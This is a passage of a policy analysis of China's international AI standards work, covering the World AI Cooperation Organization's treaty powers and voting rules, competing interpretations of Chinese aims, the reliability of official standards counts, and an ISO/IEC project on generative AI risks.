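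The commission that released the plan had also helped to issue the 2024 Guidelines, so one of the agencies that set the industrial agenda was now addressing foreign governments. The plan came with a collection of ten stories about China's AI cooperation abroad.

MIIT guided a second plan, on AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls for countries to manage ethical risks throughout a system's life, in light of their national conditions, and for developers to share technology that explains AI decisions, protects privacy or reduces bias. MIIT intends to carry out the plan with international organizations and to focus on developing countries. Xinhua does not mention technical standards, but fairness and explainability are also headings in the 2024 Guidelines, so any common methods that emerge could be used in Chinese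 standards work.

### WAICO and its power over standards

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November. He hoped WAICO would provide public goods through cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

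Twenty-nine countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attending. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

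Article 3 of the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions, according to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. One is to align and coordinate members' AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The others include matching supply with demand among members, building AI skills, encouraging open-source development and cooperating with other international organizations.

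"Align and coordinate" presupposes standards that already exist or that a body other than WAICO is writing. Suppose two members require different tests for the error rate of face-recognition software. Through WAICO, they could agree to accept each other's results, or they could choose one test and each adopt it through its own standards body. That test might come from ISO, China or either of the two countries. Members could also agree in advance which proposals to support at ISO, IEC or ITU.

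None of WAICO's six functions is to draft or publish standards. The agreement creates only a Council and a Secretariat, without the technical committees that draft standards at ISO, though the Council can set up subsidiary bodies. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines, but he cites no article that would give them that force. An international organization normally has only the powers its treaty gives it, expressly or by implication. If the Council wanted to issue standards, it would have to argue that the task of aligning them implies a power to write them.

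The wording is also a stock phrase, which is a reason not to read too much into it. Xi used it at APEC, and the 2026 cooperation plan repeats it. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian regional group that includes China and Russia, adopted nearly the same words in a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

### How WAICO would decide

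The Council makes decisions at plenary sessions, where two-thirds of all members must be present. It decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The table gives the minimum numbers when only a quorum attends and everyone votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

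With 29 members, two-thirds attendance means 20 members, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 14 must vote in favour. Magliveras gives 13, which is one too few. He also writes that one vote could pass a decision in an organization of three members, but this could happen only if the second member present abstained, since abstainers do not usually count as voting. His broader concern is sound, because in an organization of 29 or 38 members, a little under half could decide for all.

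The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with a small fraction of its signatories. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, as Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports. The agreement then needed two more ratifications.

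Any state can apply to join WAICO, subject to the Council's approval. This fits China's objection to closed groups, but it does not ensure that all states will join. Magliveras expects the European Union and other Western states to stay out, partly because they have AI rules of their own, and thinks WAICO's promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America.

### A rival to ISO and IEC?

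China's own texts suggest that it does not currently aim to compete with the bodies that write international standards, though an organization of governments that aligns technical standards could in time do so. In the 2025 action plan, a year before it signed the WAICO agreement, China undertook to work through ITU, ISO and IEC. Chinese officials also still have targets for adopting international standards and for taking part in developing new ones, and both targets would lose much of their purpose if China turned away from ISO and IEC.

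Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists three early priorities for WAICO: building skills in developing countries, practical cooperation in technology and industry, and support for the UN. Issuing standards is not among them. Xinhua describes WAICO as a platform for exchange that will not place "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development or affect their cooperation with others.

These assurances have gaps. The 2025 action plan does not bind WAICO, and as Magliveras summarises it, the function of cooperating with other international organizations includes no particular role for ISO or IEC. It is also unclear what members should do if a standard they have agreed on differs from an ISO one.

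World Trade Organization rules would normally favour the international standard, but they contain no list of approved bodies. They define an international body as one whose membership is open to at least all WTO members. WAICO might claim to qualify because any state can apply, but its requirement of Council approval could count against it. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an agreement which new countries could join only by invitation was not open in this sense. WAICO would also have to show that other countries recognised its work on standards.

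The platform for matching supply with demand may affect standards sooner than any of this. If a member uses it to buy a Chinese traffic-management system, it will also get that system's data formats and interfaces, and later suppliers will have to make their products compatible with them. Chinese railway standards have spread in much the same way, through the lines that China builds abroad.

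## Dominance, domestic reform or cooperation: how the documents are read

Readers disagree about what China's standards documents aim to do. Some see a bid to control the rules for new technologies. Others see an effort to repair a weak domestic system and think foreigners have read too much into it. Chinese officials say they want a larger share in a system that everyone uses. These readings overlap, but they lead to different expectations about how China behaves in committees and what its published totals mean.

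### A bid for control

In 2020 Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the American consultancy Horizon Advisory, read SAC's work priorities for that year as a preview of a coming China Standards 2035 plan, especially its international side. Ray Bowen, an American analyst, went further the same year, testifying to a US congressional commission that a "China standards" campaign promoted Chinese standards along the Belt and Road and tied technical standards to military needs.

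Those who see a bid for dominance start from the royalties that standards bring and the cost to customers of switching away. In China, the Party can also pressure companies. To these readers, CESI's phrase about "commanding heights" looks like a plain statement of intent. On this view, China need not break any rules, because even Chinese experts who follow them add to the party-state's power when their proposals succeed.

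Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China used to export infrastructure with its technical standards attached, and now also wants to rewrite the norms and institutions of AI governance. In Basu's account, exports increase China's material power, while diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the United Nations.

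Basu's evidence comes mostly from UN diplomacy and has little on technical standards. One example is a Chinese language model that might censor talk of the right to protest wherever a customer runs it, but the model could do that without any international standard. Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institution, WAICO. Two months later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. That part of the essay is out of date, though a government can join WAICO without accepting Chinese views on state control.

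Other versions rely on a plan that no government body issued. *Shaping Next Generation Technology*, from the Indian think tank ORCA, credits "the ambitious plan for 2035" with making standard-setting a key objective of China's high-tech growth. China does have this ambition, as CESI's white papers show, but the plan's supposed contents are not evidence of it.

### Reform at home

Naomi Wilson, who handled Asia policy for a technology trade association, argued the opposite in 2020. Wilson's *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* compared the expected plan to Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that had alarmed foreign governments. Wilson thought both were meant largely to motivate a Chinese audience, and advised Americans not to believe China's "own hype". Wilson also argued that companies choose the standards that suit their products, so a government can't make the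 world's engineers adopt bad ones. The association's members had an interest in keeping Chinese firms in the standards committees, but Wilson's account of the rules is accurate.

Wilson also treated the plan as real, and said it set benchmarks such as raising the number of Chinese standards that become international. The 2021 Outline has no such target. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) read the Outline as a nudge towards a greater role for industry, within a system the state still guides. In Europe, LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) found that people often asserted the risks of Chinese influence without demonstrating them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote in ChinaFile that the reality was "much more mundane" than talk of domination suggested.

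In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) make the fullest case that the Chinese government's critics misunderstand how standards bodies work. They don't regard that government as trustworthy, but they argue that the United States could do more damage by trying to shut China out than China does by taking part.

Their one clear mistake about the documents was to read the conversion-rate target as a measure of how closely domestic standards match international ones. They called the target unrealistic for the foreseeable future, but officials have since reported meeting it.

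### A larger share in a common system

Chinese officials describe their work as a contribution. Wang (2026), in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*, quotes Sun Wei, deputy head of SAMR's department of standards innovation, offering the world "mature, replicable" Chinese solutions for using AI in industry.

The director of a Fudan University centre on cyberspace governance wrote in the newspaper Global Times (*生成式AI风险治理有了“中国方案”*, 2026) that countries agree on safety and transparency but differ on how to classify risks, how to run tests and what to tell each other when something goes wrong. A standard could give them a common method. For instance, if platforms stored records of a video's origin in compatible formats, one platform could check material that came from another. Small firms could reuse a model supplier's test documents instead of assembling an evaluation team.

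Some foreign officials welcome this work. At a meeting of APEC's standards subcommittee in Dalian in August 2026, its vice-chair, Byung Goo Kang, called the two issues China had raised that year important. The meeting covered standards for responsible AI, among other subjects, according to China Daily's *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI* (2026).

The official reading is hard to test because almost any conduct fits it. A government that wanted control would also offer solutions, send experts and praise consensus. Better evidence would come from cases in which Chinese delegates had to choose between a Chinese proposal and a good foreign one.

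### What "internationalization" means

In Chinese policy, "internationalization" means both adopting international standards in China and promoting Chinese standards abroad. According to SESEC's summary, Cao Lili of the state's standardization institute gave three reasons for it: aligning domestic standards with international rules lowers trade barriers, shared standards tie China's industries more closely to those of its partners, and working together reflects China's idea of consultation and joint benefit. Cao also called internationalization a strategic tool for making China more competitive.

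For AI, the emphasis is increasingly international. The 2024 Guidelines, in CSET's translation, call for coordinating the "research, formulation, implementation, and internationalization of standards", with internationalization as the last stage. By November 2026, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily was describing a change from "active participation" to "leading". Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, adds that officials had released 15 national AI standards in foreign languages and were having 78 translated into 12 languages.

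Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that China can also take a domestic standard through ITU, where they consider the safeguards weak, and then require the "international" version at home. China would formally comply with WTO rules, but foreign companies would have to adapt to a Chinese standard. This concern doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two readings, because China would be using its influence abroad to protect its domestic market.

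### Whether the state can steer a committee

Beijing can tell Chinese delegates what to do. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that, in two meetings on telecom standards, Chinese participants had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. Such an order can move a whole bloc in organizations where each company has its own vote, but China has only one vote at ISO and IEC, however many companies it instructs.

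To find out how common such conduct was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read what 15 private-sector organizations, most of them industry associations, had told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2021. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that the concern existed. The sample is small, and the organizations may have kept quiet because they feared trouble in China or a clumsy American response. Still, American standards professionals also said in private that manipulation was the exception.

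Some forms of pressure break no rules. OXIL, a British research group, reports complaints from anonymous insiders that Chinese representatives sent scores of papers to overstretched working groups shortly before meetings and repeatedly resubmitted requests for new work. The Chinese government also pays for the staff and time needed to write strong early drafts, and the people who write those drafts often have a large influence on the final text.

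The Chinese state can influence which proposals reach standards bodies and how well prepared they are. It has much less power over which ones pass, and least over whether anyone uses them. ITU is the body most vulnerable to state influence. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that bloc voting tends to occur in bodies like ITU, whose members are governments, and that Chinese participants have made dozens of poor proposals there. Many companies responded by leaving ITU or ignoring its standards, which limits what China gains from getting one adopted.

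### What the official totals count

Wilson, like Sheehan and Feldgoise, traces the poor proposals partly to subsidies. The Chinese government pays companies by the number of contributions they make, so a company can earn money from a proposal that a committee rejects. US security officials have made a similar mistake. According to *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023), from the American think tank ITIF, they used NIST's participation data to equate rising Chinese submissions with rising influence. Technical skill matters more than the number of submissions, though submissions are easier to count.

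The latest official totals need the same care.

| Total | Who gave it, and when | What it covers | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 international AI standards | SAMR, November 2026 | ISO and IEC work that China leads | The period, and how many are finished |
| Nearly 200 key AI standards | MIIT, August 2026 | Domestic standards "so far" | The meaning of "key" |
| 285 international standards | SAMR, February 2026 | All fields, released in 2025 | How many concern AI |
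| 1,079 international standards | SAMR, November 2025 | All fields, 2021 to 2025 | Whether all are finished |
| 532 international standards | SAC's international department, November 2025 | All fields, 2021 to 2025 | Why it is about half of 1,079 |

The 78 standards consist of 29 foundational ones, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports in English that China "has spearheaded" their development, which sounds as if the work is finished. In Chinese, Sun used 研制 ("develop"), which can equally describe unfinished work. The wording for the sector standards was looser still: SAMR had coordinated 15 technical bodies to lead in "promoting" their development.

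One of Sun's examples, the first part of a series on predictive maintenance, which uses AI to anticipate when machines will fail, has been published. Another, a standard on AI in the running of smart cities that involved experts from 16 countries, had only been approved as a project. The director at Fudan, who supports the whole effort, wrote that the totals reflect participation and groundwork.

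SAMR's count of 78 is nearly four times the 2024 Guidelines' target of 20 international standards by the end of 2026. The two numbers do not cover the same period, and the target counts participation while SAMR counts leadership, but leading a project includes participating in it. ISO projects usually take 18 months to three years, so most of those still unfinished in November 2026 must have been active after the Guidelines appeared. China has therefore very probably met the target, which also suggests that the target was low. The count still indicates growth, since CESI's 2021 white paper credited China with only one initiative in its review of international AI work.

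The domestic total of nearly 200 key standards is less informative. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), a Xinhua report, attributes the figure to Xin Guobin, an MIIT vice-minister. The 2024 Guidelines called for over 50 new standards by 2026, but the total doesn't show how many are new. It also doesn't indicate a decline from the 215 that CESI counted in 2021, because CESI included standards at the planning stage.

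None of these totals measures how much the standards are used. The best evidence of use at the November briefing was ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data quality standard that China led and ISO and IEC published in 2024. Fan Kefeng, now a vice-president of CESI, said that European Union bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for checking whether AI systems comply with the rules. Fan has an interest in making this claim, and a reference is weaker than a requirement. Even so, if European assessors do use the standard, that would be stronger evidence of Chinese influence than a few dozen new projects.

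### Why there are both 1,079 and 532

SESEC's summary of a SAC briefing on 4 November 2025 gives two totals for the standards China "led" during the 14th Five-Year Plan period. It attributes the figure of 1,079 to SAMR's data and the figure of 532 to Xiao Han, head of SAC's international cooperation department.

SAMR's yearly figures fit a five-year total of 1,079 better than one of 532. China led 285 international standards in 2025, up 26.7 percent from about 225 in 2024, which makes 510 for the two years. A total of 532 would leave only 22 standards for 2021, 2022 and 2023 together. A total of 1,079 would leave 569, or about 190 a year, which is consistent with a steady rise. The briefing took place before the end of 2025, but two missing months would not change the comparison much.

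Xiao's count of proposals has the same problem. Xiao gave 880 for the whole period, but SAMR reported 505 for 2025 alone, which would leave an average of fewer than 100 a year for the other four years. A misprint is unlikely because both of Xiao's totals look low. Xiao's department may have stopped counting earlier or included fewer organizations. The figure of 1,079 fits SAMR's annual series better, and 532 is unreliable as a five-year total until officials publish their method.

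### China's place in SC 42

Sun said that nearly 400 Chinese experts had registered in the AI field at ISO and IEC, according to China National Radio's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026). SC 42 accounts for 155 of these registrations, with at least one in every working group. The Chinese term, 人次, counts a person once for each place held, so the number of individuals may be smaller.

These registrations are not posts, and the reports of the briefing give no figures for other countries. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts took part in SC 42's plenary in Singapore in April 2026, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The 155 can't be treated as a share of the 250, because one number counts registrations and the other attendance. Extra experts give China no extra votes, but they let it follow all the drafts at once and comment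 on each, which smaller countries can rarely do.

Countries are easier to compare across ISO as a whole. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that China took part in 668 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005, and ranked third behind Britain and Germany. It held 69 secretariats, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. Xiao later reported that China had gained 26 more secretariats in international bodies during the five-year plan, along with 30 more committee chairs and 486 more working-group convenors. A country can get a secretariat by founding the committee, as China did with an ISO committee on innovative logistics in which over 30 countries now participate.

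### The guideline on generative AI risks

At the November 2026 briefing, SAMR highlighted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. It said China had developed the guideline with multiple countries, and called it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The ISO and IEC documents are more precise.

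SAC made the proposal in April 2024. The proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), named Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. It proposed a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full International Standard. The specification was meant to fill gaps in two existing standards, on AI risk management and AI management systems, by listing risks specific to generative AI and stating who should deal with each.

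By October the proposer had changed to SC 42 itself, with an official of its American secretariat as the contact, according to the ballot form, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). Alibaba's project leader stayed. Members voted between 29 October 2024 and 22 January 2025. The project started on 12 February 2025 in SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, according to DIN's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2025), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards institute.

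Neither form lists a co-sponsoring country. SAMR's "multiple countries" could still be accurate, because other members have to commit experts to any new project. But every successful proposal meets that condition, so the phrase need not mean that a special coalition backed China.

The risks on the form would be familiar to policymakers in Washington or Brussels. They include help with making weapons, invented facts, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement and overreliance on AI. One entry covers output that conflicts with "regulations and ethics", which each government could interpret in its own way. Nothing in the form requires political censorship, so this project gives little support to the fear that China is writing its values into AI standards.

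The claim to be first is harder to settle. ITU's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2026), a parallel text, dates from before 2025. China supports that one too, together with Alibaba, China Unicom and a South Korean university. In June 2026 an ITU study group judged it ready for the approval procedure, which gives governments a say. At the Singapore plenary, SC 42 also discussed a proposal from Singapore on how to test generative AI systems, so China is not alone in bringing such work to the committee.

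According to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026), SC 42's guideline reached the committee-draft stage on 8 May 2026, when members began to study and vote on the text. SAC had planned that step for August 2025 and publication for January 2027. The draft was almost nine months late, so publication on time looks unlikely.
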